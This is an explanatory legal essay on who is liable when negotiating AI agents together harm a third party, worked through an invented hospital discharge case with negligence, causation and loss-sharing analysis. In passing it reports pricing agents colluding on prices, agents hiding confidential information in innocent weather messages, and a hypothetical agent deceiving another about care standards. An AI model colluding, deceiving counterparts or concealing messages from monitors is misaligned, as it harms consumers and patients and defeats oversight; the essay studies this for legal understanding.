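Experiments suggest that AI agents can collude on prices. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) cites simulations by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level, though the results depended on how their prompts were worded. It also cites a finding by Keppo and colleagues that larger and more varied groups of agents colluded less. The CMA describes the research as young and says there is no overall consensus yet.

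The Chapter I prohibition in UK competition law applies to an agreement or a "concerted practice" between businesses, which roughly means that they knowingly cooperate instead of competing. The prohibition clearly applies when people make an agreement and use software to carry it out. The law firm Bristows gives the example of Trod, an online poster seller that the CMA fined £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor, GB eye, not to undercut each other on Amazon. Businesses can also break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a shared supplier. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* describes a current investigation into hotels that allegedly shared pricing data through a tool run by CoStar.

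The two shops did neither. Each watched public prices and responded to them, as a human manager may lawfully do. As in the hospital case, the harm comes from the combination of two permitted choices. The DRCF paper notes that harmful behaviour can arise across a network of agents even when each one looks benign, which makes the behaviour hard to detect and to attribute to anyone.

The case would be easier if the agents had messaged each other about prices. If a conversation between two agents can bind their owners to a contract, it would be odd if it could not also count as an agreement between those owners under competition law. But the evidence might be hard to find, as the CMA cites an experiment in which agents learned to hide confidential information in innocent-looking messages about the weather.

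When there is no agreement, the CMA can open a market investigation, which lets it address coordination between businesses without proving that they reached an understanding. It can change how the market works in future, but it cannot fine the shops for the high prices they have already charged, because they broke no rule.

### The patient is not a party

These contract rules determine whether the hospital and the monitoring company owe each other anything under the plan. They were not made for the injured heart patient, and a court that set the plan aside would not undo the injury. The Solicitors Journal notes that contract is of less use to third-party victims because they lack *privity*, meaning that they are not parties to the agreement and generally cannot sue on it. The two organisations could also have agreed in advance which of them would bear such a loss, but that would only divide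 the cost between them.

Some legal systems make exceptions. German courts, for example, allow certain outsiders to claim under a contract when the parties could foresee that poor performance would injure them. Even there, the patient would have to show that someone broke the contract, and both organisations kept to the terms their agents agreed, which were discharge on day 3 and checks every 48 hours.

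The patient may have a separate contract with the hospital for treatment. But a hospital normally promises careful treatment and does not guarantee a good result, so the patient would still have to show that it had been careless.

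## Who was at fault if every agent kept to its instructions?

The patient's other option is to sue for negligence, which does not require a contract with the defendant. In English law, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

A hospital owes a duty of care to its patients, and a company that agrees to monitor a heart patient at home almost certainly does too. Breach of that duty is harder to establish, because neither agent disobeyed its instructions and no doctor or nurse made a decision about this patient's plan that a court could criticise. If anyone was careless, it was probably someone who set up the negotiation or should have checked its result.

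### The Taskforce's legal statement

The most detailed account of how English law handles such cases is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Courts do not have to follow the statement, but English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*). English law serves here as a worked example, since the invented hospital is in an EU country and that country's national law would decide the patient's claim.

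Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who sat on the statement's expert group, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, but not data protection or the formation of contracts by AI. The Taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with most of these harms. Companies that supply AI to one another will mainly divide liability by contract, while people outside those contracts will mainly rely on negligence. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrow-purpose application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable for uses it could not foresee. On this view, the patient should seek compensation from the two organisations and perhaps the suppliers of their agents, but probably not from the companies that trained the underlying models.

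The Taskforce's main questions do not include what happens when two owners' agents together cause harm. *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026), a lecture given in Sydney, lists three main questions that the statement answers: when developers and others in the supply chain are liable, when users are liable, and when professionals are liable for not using AI. One of the statement's examples comes closer. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push its pollution above a threshold. But the example is about causation and assumes that both plants were negligent, whereas the heart patient has to prove negligence first.

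### No vicarious liability for an AI agent

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's negligence, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains why the Taskforce thinks this cannot apply to an AI. A person can be vicariously liable only for someone who is liable themselves, and an AI cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. The hospital could still be vicariously liable for an employee who used AI carelessly, such as the manager who wrote the discharge agent's mandate.

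The reasoning is sound, but the result is awkward. Suppose a discharge nurse had agreed by phone with the company to send the patient home on day 3 with checks every 48 hours. A court would probably find the nurse negligent, and the hospital would have to pay however carefully it had trained and supervised its staff. If an AI agent agrees to the same plan, the patient has no such claim and must find a human mistake elsewhere. This also differs from contract law, which treats the agent's acceptance as the hospital's own.

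American courts might instead extend *respondeat superior*, the doctrine of an employer's vicarious liability, to AI agents that act for their designers or users, a step that *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests is plausible. Because an employer is liable only when the employee was at fault, courts would need a standard for judging the agent's conduct. If they compared that conduct with a competent nurse's, the patient would probably win.

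### A duty the hospital cannot hand over

An organisation with a *non-delegable* duty may give the work to someone else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. Such duties protect people like pupils and patients, who are in an organisation's care and cannot control how it looks after them.

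The Taskforce applied this to an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) that buys an AI diagnostic tool. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It may try to recover some of the compensation it pays from the developer afterwards.

The same duty could help the heart patient with the problem of two owners. If checking on the patient at home is part of the care the hospital took on, the hospital is liable for the monitoring company's negligence as well as its own. The patient can then recover damages from the hospital by proving that either organisation was negligent. The company would not be liable for the hospital's mistakes. The hospital could avoid liability for the company's negligence if the monitoring was a separate service, such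 as one the patient's insurer had arranged.

It is less clear whether the duty covers a mistake by the AI that no person could reasonably have prevented. Mishcon de Reya say the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. However, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe *Woodland* as a rule about harm from a contractor's *negligence*, and in the Taskforce's example the hospital tries to blame a developer for a defect. If neither the hospital nor the company nor any supplier was negligent, a court would have to extend the rule to help the patient.

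### Where the carelessness could lie

The fault lies most plausibly in the mandates. The hospital had authorised the 9% plan before the negotiation began, because it did not link its two limits. The company had done the same. Either organisation could have found the danger just by asking its clinicians which of the permitted combinations was worst.

A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care weighs the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of preventing it. Suppose every serious deterioration costs €400,000, as this one did. The expected cost of the agreed plan is 9% of that, or €36,000 per patient. The company's offer, the riskier of the two opening offers, had an expected cost of 4%, or €16,000. The agreed plan adds €20,000 per patient in expected cost, which a clinician could have prevented by spending a few minutes writing one more rule.

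The hospital might reply that other hospitals also set one limit per term. Under the *Bolam* test, which Clyde & Co expect to remain central, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did. But a later case, *Bolitho*, lets a court reject professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. It is hard to think of a logical reason for authorising an agent to accept a plan that the hospital's own cardiologists would refuse.

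The fault may also lie in the choice of tool. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a court may examine which AI an organisation deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it should have used AI at all. The hospital could have simulated negotiations between its agent and a plausible opponent. These would probably have exposed the problem, because swapping one concession for another is a natural trade. If the supplier's software could record only one limit per term, the supplier might also be negligent, as the developer of an application with a narrow purpose.

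A hospital might also be careless in letting its agent deal with agents it knows nothing about. Natasha Blycha and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that organisations should admit only registered agents, whose records identify a legally responsible person. This could keep out impostors, but it would have done little to help the heart patient. The hospital knew which company it was dealing with, the company's agent was honest, and registering both agents would not have shown anyone that their mandates were unsafe together.

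Finally, either organisation could have checked the completed plan. Clyde & Co point out that professionals who do not properly oversee an AI system's output risk a finding of negligence. The check would not need a doctor, because a few lines of ordinary code could reject a plan that combines discharge on day 3 with checks every 48 hours. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes one of the Taskforce's examples, in which a radiologist may be negligent for not using a highly effective cancer-detection system that was available at reasonable cost. If so, an organisation can surely be negligent for leaving out a safety check that costs much less.

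Each organisation might say that it relied on the other. The hospital could have expected the company's nurses to choose a safe interval, and the company could have expected the hospital's doctors to decide when the patient was fit to leave. Professionals often rely on one another in this way, and it is reasonable to do so. But each organisation had put an agent in place of its own staff, so each had good reason to ask whether the other had done the same.

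### How much must they have foreseen?

Both organisations would probably argue that they could not have foreseen this particular deal. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer is liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That wording favours the patient, because only the kind of act has to be foreseeable, not the particular deal. But the organisations would rely on the Taskforce's view, which Mandagere also reports, that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict.

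Blycha and colleagues favour the broader approach. They argue that the defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They add that published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions have put owners on notice.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

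*Hughes* is less useful on breach, because the workers had already been careless in leaving the manhole unattended and the dispute was about whether liability extended to an unexpected explosion. A court decides whether someone was careless by asking what a reasonable person would have done about the risks they could foresee. The risk that "an agent might do something harmful" is too vague to suggest any particular precaution. The published incidents do not help much either, because they involved agents that exceeded their instructions, whereas these two agents kept to theirs.

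A court should instead ask whether each organisation could foresee that its agent would give up one safety-relevant term to gain another. Each could, because it had sent its agent to trade those terms. It did not need to foresee the exact 9% risk or the order of the messages. Once the patient has proved carelessness, *Hughes* helps again, because unnoticed deterioration at home is the harm the checks were supposed to prevent.

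### Yao's test

In *Acting with AI*, Yao accepts that a general kind of foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can divide fault among several parties. Yao would have courts examine the log of the interaction between a person and an agent, identify the harmful step, and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step?
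- Was the step within the agent's declared scope and the permissions it had?
- Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected a third party, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

When an agent pursues the user's objective by means the user had not authorised, as in the Davos sponsorship, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for how the contractor works. Liability then tends to fall on the developer or deployer that did not set suitable limits on the agent. When an agent replaces the user's objective with a new one, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has departed so far from the job that the employer is no longer liable. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

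For the hospital's agent, the answer to all four questions is yes. The hospital wanted to free beds, and conceding on the checks helped its agent secure an early discharge. The mandate permitted both terms, but the plan put a patient at risk and the agent did not ask anyone to confirm it. The company's log would lead to the same answers. Neither agent used unauthorised means or changed its objective, so neither of Yao's comparisons fits.

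Yao's remaining rule requires an agent to obtain confirmation before a high-risk action. Yao treats this mainly as part of the developer's duty of care. The rule identifies a missing safeguard, but it cannot divide responsibility between two owners, because Yao designed the test for one person working with one agent. It is also hard to say which step was harmful. The last agent to concede would appear to have taken the harmful step, but only because of the order of turns.

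### Do opposing negotiators act together?

Yao's legal starting point is the American rule on concerted action, in section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries of US law. On Yao's account, a person can share liability for another's conduct in any of three situations:

- they act with the other person under a common design
- they knowingly give substantial help or encouragement to the other person's breach of duty
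- they substantially help to bring about a wrongful result while breaching a duty of their own

Negotiators can act in concert even when they want opposite things, as two drivers in a street race do. In *Bierczynski v Rogers* (1968), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against both drivers in a race, even though only one of their cars hit the victims' car. Each was trying to beat the other, but they created the danger together by racing. The hospital's and company's agents likewise created the danger together by agreeing to the plan.

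The important difference is that anyone who races on a public road knows it is dangerous, whereas neither organisation knew that its agent had agreed to an unsafe plan. The design they shared, to send a patient home with monitoring, was not wrongful, and neither organisation knowingly helped the other to breach a duty.

The rule about helping while breaching one's own duty fits better, because each organisation's careless mandate made the other's more dangerous. But to use it against either the hospital or the company, the patient must first prove that the organisation breached its own duty. Concerted action therefore cannot replace proof of fault, although it may affect how much each organisation pays.

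### If neither organisation was negligent

In the hospital case, a court would probably find both organisations negligent, since each authorised a plan that its own clinicians would have refused. It might find neither negligent if medical trials had shown early discharge and infrequent checks to be each safe on its own, and nobody had yet studied them together, because careful clinicians might then have approved the same plan.

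Complexity could lead to the same result. If the agents negotiated 20 terms with two options each, there would be more than a million possible plans, too many for people to review. A clinical team could reasonably check all 190 pairs of terms for dangerous combinations. But if the danger arose only from a particular set of four terms, the team would have to check 4,845 sets to be sure of finding it. A court might well decide that reasonable care did not require this.

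The patient's negligence claim would then fail. Clyde & Co describe a similar problem when a clinician reasonably relies on an AI output that turns out to be wrong, and say the patient may need to consider a claim against the tool's developer or supplier. If the developer and supplier were not at fault either, the Taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The patient bears the €400,000 loss unless some rule imposes liability without fault.

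US product liability law sometimes lets a court infer a defect from the fact that a product malfunctioned. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule that would make negligence claims easier when an AI model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This might help the victim of an agent that deceives the other side to get private information, but the hospital's and company's agents only made an ordinary trade.

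The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is less satisfied with existing law than the Taskforce is. In September, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. It also criticised powerful developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee can be right about redress even if the Taskforce is right that courts can apply the existing rules, because negligence law clearly gives the patient nothing if everyone took reasonable care.

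## Who caused the harm, and how is the loss divided?

If a court finds both organisations negligent, the patient must still prove that the negligence caused the injury, because some heart patients get worse even under the safest plan. The court may then have to decide how much of the €400,000 each organisation pays.

Courts have developed different rules for the different ways two parties can be connected to one harm. The harm may have required both contributions, either contribution may have been enough to cause it alone, or only one party may have caused it and nobody can tell which. The ordinary rule is enough for the hospital case.

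### Would the patient have deteriorated anyway?

Courts ordinarily test cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without this party's conduct, which is called the *but-for test*. The claimant has to show a probability above 50% that it would not have happened.

Suppose 100 patients like this one go home on day 3 with checks every 48 hours, and nine deteriorate seriously. If they had stayed until day 5, only four would have deteriorated, which suggests that early discharge made the difference for five of the nine (56%). If they had gone home on day 3 but had daily checks, only two would have deteriorated, so the longer interval made the difference for seven (78%). Both figures are above 50%, so a court could find that each choice caused the injury.

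The percentages add up to more than 100% because the but-for test counts a patient against both organisations when only the combination of early discharge and infrequent checks caused the harm. On the simplest reading of the figures, this was true of four of the nine patients. Of the other five, one would have deteriorated under any plan, one deteriorated because of early discharge alone, and three because of infrequent checks alone.

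This calculation treats excess risk as the probability of causation, which requires two assumptions. One is that anyone who would deteriorate under a safer plan would also deteriorate under a riskier one. That could be false, since someone might catch an infection during two more days on a ward, but then 56% and 78% would be minimum figures. The other is that this patient is typical. If the patient's own risk after a day-5 discharge with 48-hour checks was 5% instead of 4%, the 56% would fall to 44%, and early discharge would no longer count as a cause. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several UK Supreme Court justices warned against deciding what caused one person's disease from population statistics alone.

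### Either agent could have blocked the plan

The 56% comes from comparing two discharge dates, but the hospital's mistake was to leave a rule out of its mandate. It would be more exact to ask what the agents would have agreed if the mandate had included the rule.

An expert could try to answer this by experiment. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks simulations with different inputs or guardrails could help prove causation. Suppose an expert corrects the hospital's mandate and runs the negotiation 100 times. In 70 runs, the agents agree on day 3 with daily checks, which carries a 2% risk. In the other 30, they agree on day 5 with 48-hour checks, which carries a 4% risk. The average risk is 2.6%, so the probability that the missing rule caused the injury is 71%.

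Correcting the company's mandate instead would probably give a similar result, because either agent could have blocked the plan. A deal between two parties needs both to accept it, so if it causes harm, each party's acceptance is normally a but-for cause. In such cases, emergence mainly complicates the question of fault. It may be hard to show that an owner should have foreseen the dangerous combination, but if a court finds that it should have, causation usually follows.

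There are exceptions. If the hospital's agent was negotiating with four companies and the other three would also have accepted the 9% plan, this company's refusal would not have protected the patient.

An owner might also argue that the other side's agent broke the chain of causation by making an independent decision. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce gives this argument little support, because it compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain even when they are deliberate. The argument is even weaker in a negotiation, where each agent invites the other to accept its offers.

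### When either choice would have been enough

Now change the figures so that either choice produces the full risk without the other.

| | Checks every 24 hours | Checks every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Home on day 5 | 1% | 9% |
| Home on day 3 | 9% | 9% |

The hospital can now truthfully say that keeping the patient until day 5 would have made no difference, because the checks were too far apart. The company can say the same of daily checks, because the patient went home too early. On the same assumptions as before, the probability that each choice was a but-for cause falls to zero, yet together the two choices raised the risk from 1% to 9%. In the textbook version, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and destroy a house that either fire alone would have destroyed.

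The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed the best-known solution, the NESS test (*necessary element of a sufficient set*). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not be enough without it. For a patient harmed under the new figures, heart disease and early discharge were together enough to produce the harm, even without the long interval between checks. Heart disease alone was not enough, so early discharge is a cause. The long interval is a cause by the same reasoning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also treats each of several independently sufficient acts as a cause.

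The patient's lawyers may be able to avoid the problem by describing the breach differently. The but-for test fails if the hospital's mistake was choosing day 3, but it succeeds if the mistake was accepting a plan it should have refused, because a careful hospital would have insisted on the one safe plan or kept the patient in. The same argument would not work against the two people with matches, because neither needed the other's consent.

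### Two waste plants and six paper mills

English courts do not generally use the NESS test in negligence cases. They sometimes relax the but-for test by asking whether a breach made a *material contribution* to the damage. The Taskforce added a discussion of this approach after consulting on its draft. According to Mishcon de Reya, the principle covers cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Mandagere adds that the harm must be one that would not have happened without the wrongdoers' collective action.

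Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example, mentioned earlier, of two waste plants whose equal discharges together take a river above a pollution threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 units. If each plant discharges 60, neither would cross it alone, so both are ordinary but-for causes, as in the original hospital figures. If each discharges 120, either would cross it alone.

Mishcon de Reya's description cannot fit a case with only two plants, however much waste they discharge, because if the river would have crossed the threshold without one plant, the other was sufficient by itself. The description fits three plants that discharge 60 units each, since any two cross the threshold together and no single plant does. The principle may therefore matter more when three or more agents negotiate and some of them could have made the deal without the others.

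Murray and Crawford's *Material Contribution, in fact… where do we stand?* describes a real, much older case of this kind, *Duke of Buccleuch v Cowan* (1866). Six paper mills released waste into a Scottish river, and each owner could blame the other five. The court held that every mill that had materially contributed to the pollution was liable.

Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both report that the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed material contribution as a more general principle, but neither names the case. The most likely candidate is *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), which concerned businesses that had to close during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their insurance covered losses from cases of disease within a set distance of the premises, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the local cases.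 Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt rejected this argument and held that an event can be a cause of a loss even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient to bring it about.

If this is the case the Taskforce had in mind, it is limited authority for negligence claims. Hamblen and Leggatt said that whether one of very many contributing events counts as a cause depends on the context, and that fault is irrelevant to what an insurer has agreed to cover. The Supreme Court also applied the but-for test strictly in *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), a claim over Japanese knotweed that had spread from the council's land. According to RICS's *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council [2024] UKSC 15* (2024), the property would have lost value anyway, so the council's later breach had not caused the loss. But the damage in that case came before any breach, whereas both causes are wrongful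 in the hospital example with the changed figures.

### When doctors cannot answer the but-for question

Courts also use "material contribution" when medical science cannot establish what would have happened without the breach, even if there is only one wrongdoer. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease from dust that came partly from properly run machines and partly from machines his employer had failed to control. He won because the dust from the employer's breach was more than a negligible part of what he had inhaled.

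Lawyers Service Newsletter (2025) describes two medical cases that could help the heart patient if nobody could estimate the four risks. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), negligent aftercare and an unrelated inflammation both weakened a patient, who inhaled her vomit and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal upheld her claim because the negligent care had contributed more than negligibly to her weakness. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a careless delay let sepsis continue for at least 2 hours and 20 minutes longer, and the Privy Council inferred that the delay had contributed to the damage to the patient's heart and lungs. The heart patient could similarly argue that infrequent checks let the deterioration continue for up to a day longer.

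In *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025), the Court of Appeal said that material contribution does not arise if the evidence settles the but-for question in either side's favour. On a strict reading, this could defeat the patient's claim under the changed figures, where the evidence shows that neither choice alone made a difference. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, because careful conduct by both organisations would have reduced the risk from 9% to 1%. In *Zgonec-Rozej*, by contrast, the judge found that the psychiatrist's breaches had made no difference to the patient's death.

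The law on material contribution is unsettled. Foster (2023), in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example*, argues that courts have misread *Bonnington* and that material contribution is only an instance of the but-for test. The Court of Appeal held in *Holmes v Poeton* (2023) that material contribution applies to indivisible diseases, meaning those whose severity does not depend on the dose, but CMS, in *Causation of indivisible diseases*, expects the question to reach the Supreme Court. The claimant in *Holmes* still lost, because his evidence showed that an industrial solvent was a risk factor for Parkinson's disease but not that it had contributed to his own.

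Wider versions of the principle could also cover many more people. *Material contribution* (Holt, 2026) describes *Smith v Fonterra*, a New Zealand claim against seven companies over climate change. Smith argues that each contributor to a harm should bear responsibility even if the harm would have occurred without that contributor, and the companies warn of open-ended liability. In May 2026 the New Zealand government announced that it would change the law to block some claims of this kind. A court might face the same worry if thousands of purchasing agents each made a shortage slightly worse.

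### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

Suppose the hospital's agent negotiates with two monitoring companies at once. Each company's agent falsely tells it that 48-hour checks are now standard after early discharge, and the hospital's agent drops its demand for daily checks. Only one of the messages led it to do so, but nobody can tell which.

In *Summers v Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third. One shot hit him in the eye, and he could not prove whose it was. The court made both hunters liable unless one of them could prove that he had not fired that shot. The German Civil Code has a similar rule for when nobody can establish which of several participants caused the damage. Under either rule, the two companies would have to sort out between themselves whose message had caused the harm.

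*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) is the main English exception. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, after inhaling asbestos while working for several employers. Scientists could not determine which exposure had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk.

The Taskforce suggests that a court might take a similar approach when an AI system is so opaque that no one can show what would otherwise have happened. Recent cases make this look optimistic. Murray and Crawford advise lawyers to use *Fairchild* only for mesothelioma. In *Rehman v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2026), families of care home residents who had died of Covid-19 could not show that the infections came from anyone's failure to follow guidance. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary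 of State for Health and Social Care* reports that the judge refused to treat an increased risk as a contribution to the harm, because this would have extended *Fairchild* to ordinary disease claims without the limits that *Fairchild* carries.

AI agents are also a poor fit for *Fairchild* because an expert can often rerun them. The expert can give the same model the same conversation with one message removed, many times if its answers vary, whereas nobody can repeat the start of a cancer with one asbestos fibre removed. If the maker has deleted the model or an owner has lost the messages, the problem is missing evidence, not a limit of science.

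In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy had developed cancer but could not identify which of many companies had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay according to its own share unless it proved that it had not made the pills. This is fair only if the products are about equally dangerous. Dividing liability by market share would make little sense between a careful negotiating agent and one that often deceives its counterparts.

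### What the patient can recover

Once the patient proves that both organisations caused a single injury, the usual English rule of *joint and several liability* makes each liable for the whole €400,000. According to the law publisher ICLR, the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Holmes* that the rule also covers someone who materially contributed to an indivisible injury. The patient can collect everything from either the hospital or the company, or some from each, but no more than €400,000 in total.

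Under *several-only liability*, each organisation owes the patient only its own share. The patient has to pursue both to recover the full amount.

*Proportionate liability* here means that a party pays according to the probability that it caused the harm, even if that probability is below 50%. Some Australian statutes use the term for several-only liability instead. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords applied the probability approach to *Fairchild* cases and made each employer liable only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma within months. English courts have generally refused to compensate patients by probability. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords refused damages for the lost chance.

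If the hospital pays the patient, it can make a *contribution claim* to recover part of the money from the company. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows this when both are liable for the same damage. The hospital does not have to wait for the patient to sue. Debevoise's *UKSC Confirms Recoverability of Voluntary Remediation Costs and Contribution Rights* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court allowed a building developer that had voluntarily repaired defects to seek contribution from an engineering firm, even though there had been no judgment or settlement. But the hospital would still have to show that the company was liable to the patient.

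### Splitting the bill

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, is one way to calculate each party's share. It adds the parties' choices one at a time, measures how much each choice increases the risk, and averages that increase over every possible order.

The safest plan carries a 1% risk. Adding the hospital's early discharge first raises the risk by 1 percentage point, and adding the company's longer interval then raises it by 7. In the reverse order, the interval adds 3 points and early discharge adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, the hospital's choice adds 3 points and the company's adds 5, for a total of 8 points of excess risk. The hospital would therefore pay three-eighths of the €400,000, or €150,000, and the company would pay €250,000. Each party's share covers the risk its choice adds alone, plus half of the 4 points that arise only from the combination.

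The calculation depends on which owner is held responsible for each term. The hospital's agent asked for early discharge, and the company's agent conceded it. The shares of the loss change if each owner is responsible for what its agent conceded, or for the rule the owner left out of the agent's mandate.

| What each owner answers for | Hospital pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| The term its agent asked for | €150,000 | €250,000 |
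| The term its agent conceded | €250,000 | €150,000 |
| The rule missing from its mandate | €200,000 | €200,000 |

The last row assumes that the agents would have reached the same safer plan if either owner had included the rule. The two omissions are then interchangeable, so the Shapley value divides the loss equally. This row fits the negligence claim best, because each organisation was careless in leaving out the rule.

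A court would not have to accept any of these figures. The 1978 Act requires a division that is "just and equitable" in view of each party's responsibility for the damage, and judges consider both how much a party's conduct contributed and how blameworthy it was. Suppose the company's nurses had warned their managers about infrequent checks after early discharge, and the managers had ignored them. The warning would not change the risks in the calculation, but it would make the company more to blame than a hospital that had overlooked the problem. A division based only on risk would also give the managers no reason to act on the next warning.

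Such judgments are imprecise. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a car hit a girl who had stepped out from behind her school minibus. The trial judge held her 90% responsible for her injuries, the appeal court 70%, and the UK Supreme Court 50%. The case concerned the victim's own share, but judges weigh the same two considerations when they divide a loss between defendants.

### Formal measures of blame

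Computer scientists have tried to make these judgments more exact. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the party's conduct. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

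If the patient was harmed only by the combination, *k* is zero and both organisations have a degree of 1. Under the changed figures, the discharge date matters only once daily checks are restored, so each organisation has a degree of 1/2. The measure gives a sensible answer where the but-for test does not. But the degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the loss.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it believed before acting. An owner can therefore be fully responsible for a harm but not to blame for it, much as a defendant in a negligence case can cause an injury without being at fault.

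Meir Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) extend this kind of analysis to groups in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. They ask how much the group believed it could reduce the probability of harm by acting differently, take into account the burden of doing so, and divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value. Suppose the hospital and the company had both believed that the effects of the two terms simply add up. They would have expected a 5% risk instead of 9%, and the Shapley value would give them 1 and 3 points of excess risk. Nobody would be to blame for the 4 points that arise only from the combination. To assign those points, a court would have to consider what the organisations should have known instead of what they believed, which is again the question of fault.

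*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) identifies a problem with the Shapley value, which can assign an agent more blame even when the agent improves the group's result. For example, suppose the hospital could give early-discharge patients a drug that reduces the risk under 48-hour checks from 9% to 8%, but raises it under daily checks from 2% to 6%. The agreed plan uses 48-hour checks, so the drug makes the patient safer. Yet the hospital's Shapley share rises from 3 points out of 8 to 4.5 out of 7, and its payment after an injury rises from €150,000 to about €257,000, which would give it a financial reason to withhold the drug.

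Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that another common measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign more blame in total than the loss being divided. Their own method avoids both problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned. That may be acceptable for evaluating a team of agents, but in a compensation scheme the patient would bear the unassigned part unless someone else had a duty to pay it.

### When one owner cannot pay

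Suppose the monitoring company is insolvent and uninsured and can pay nothing. The table uses the shares of 3 and 5 points. The row for proportionate liability also deducts the one point in nine that would have existed under the safest plan.

| Rule | Patient receives if both can pay | Patient receives if the company cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Several-only | €400,000 | €150,000 |
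| Proportionate to risk | €355,556 | €133,333 |

Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays everything, and its contribution claim for €250,000 is worthless because the company is insolvent. Under the other two rules, the patient bears the loss from the company's insolvency. As a compromise, some American states divide an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties, including the claimant if the claimant was partly at fault. This patient was not at fault, so the hospital would again pay the whole amount.

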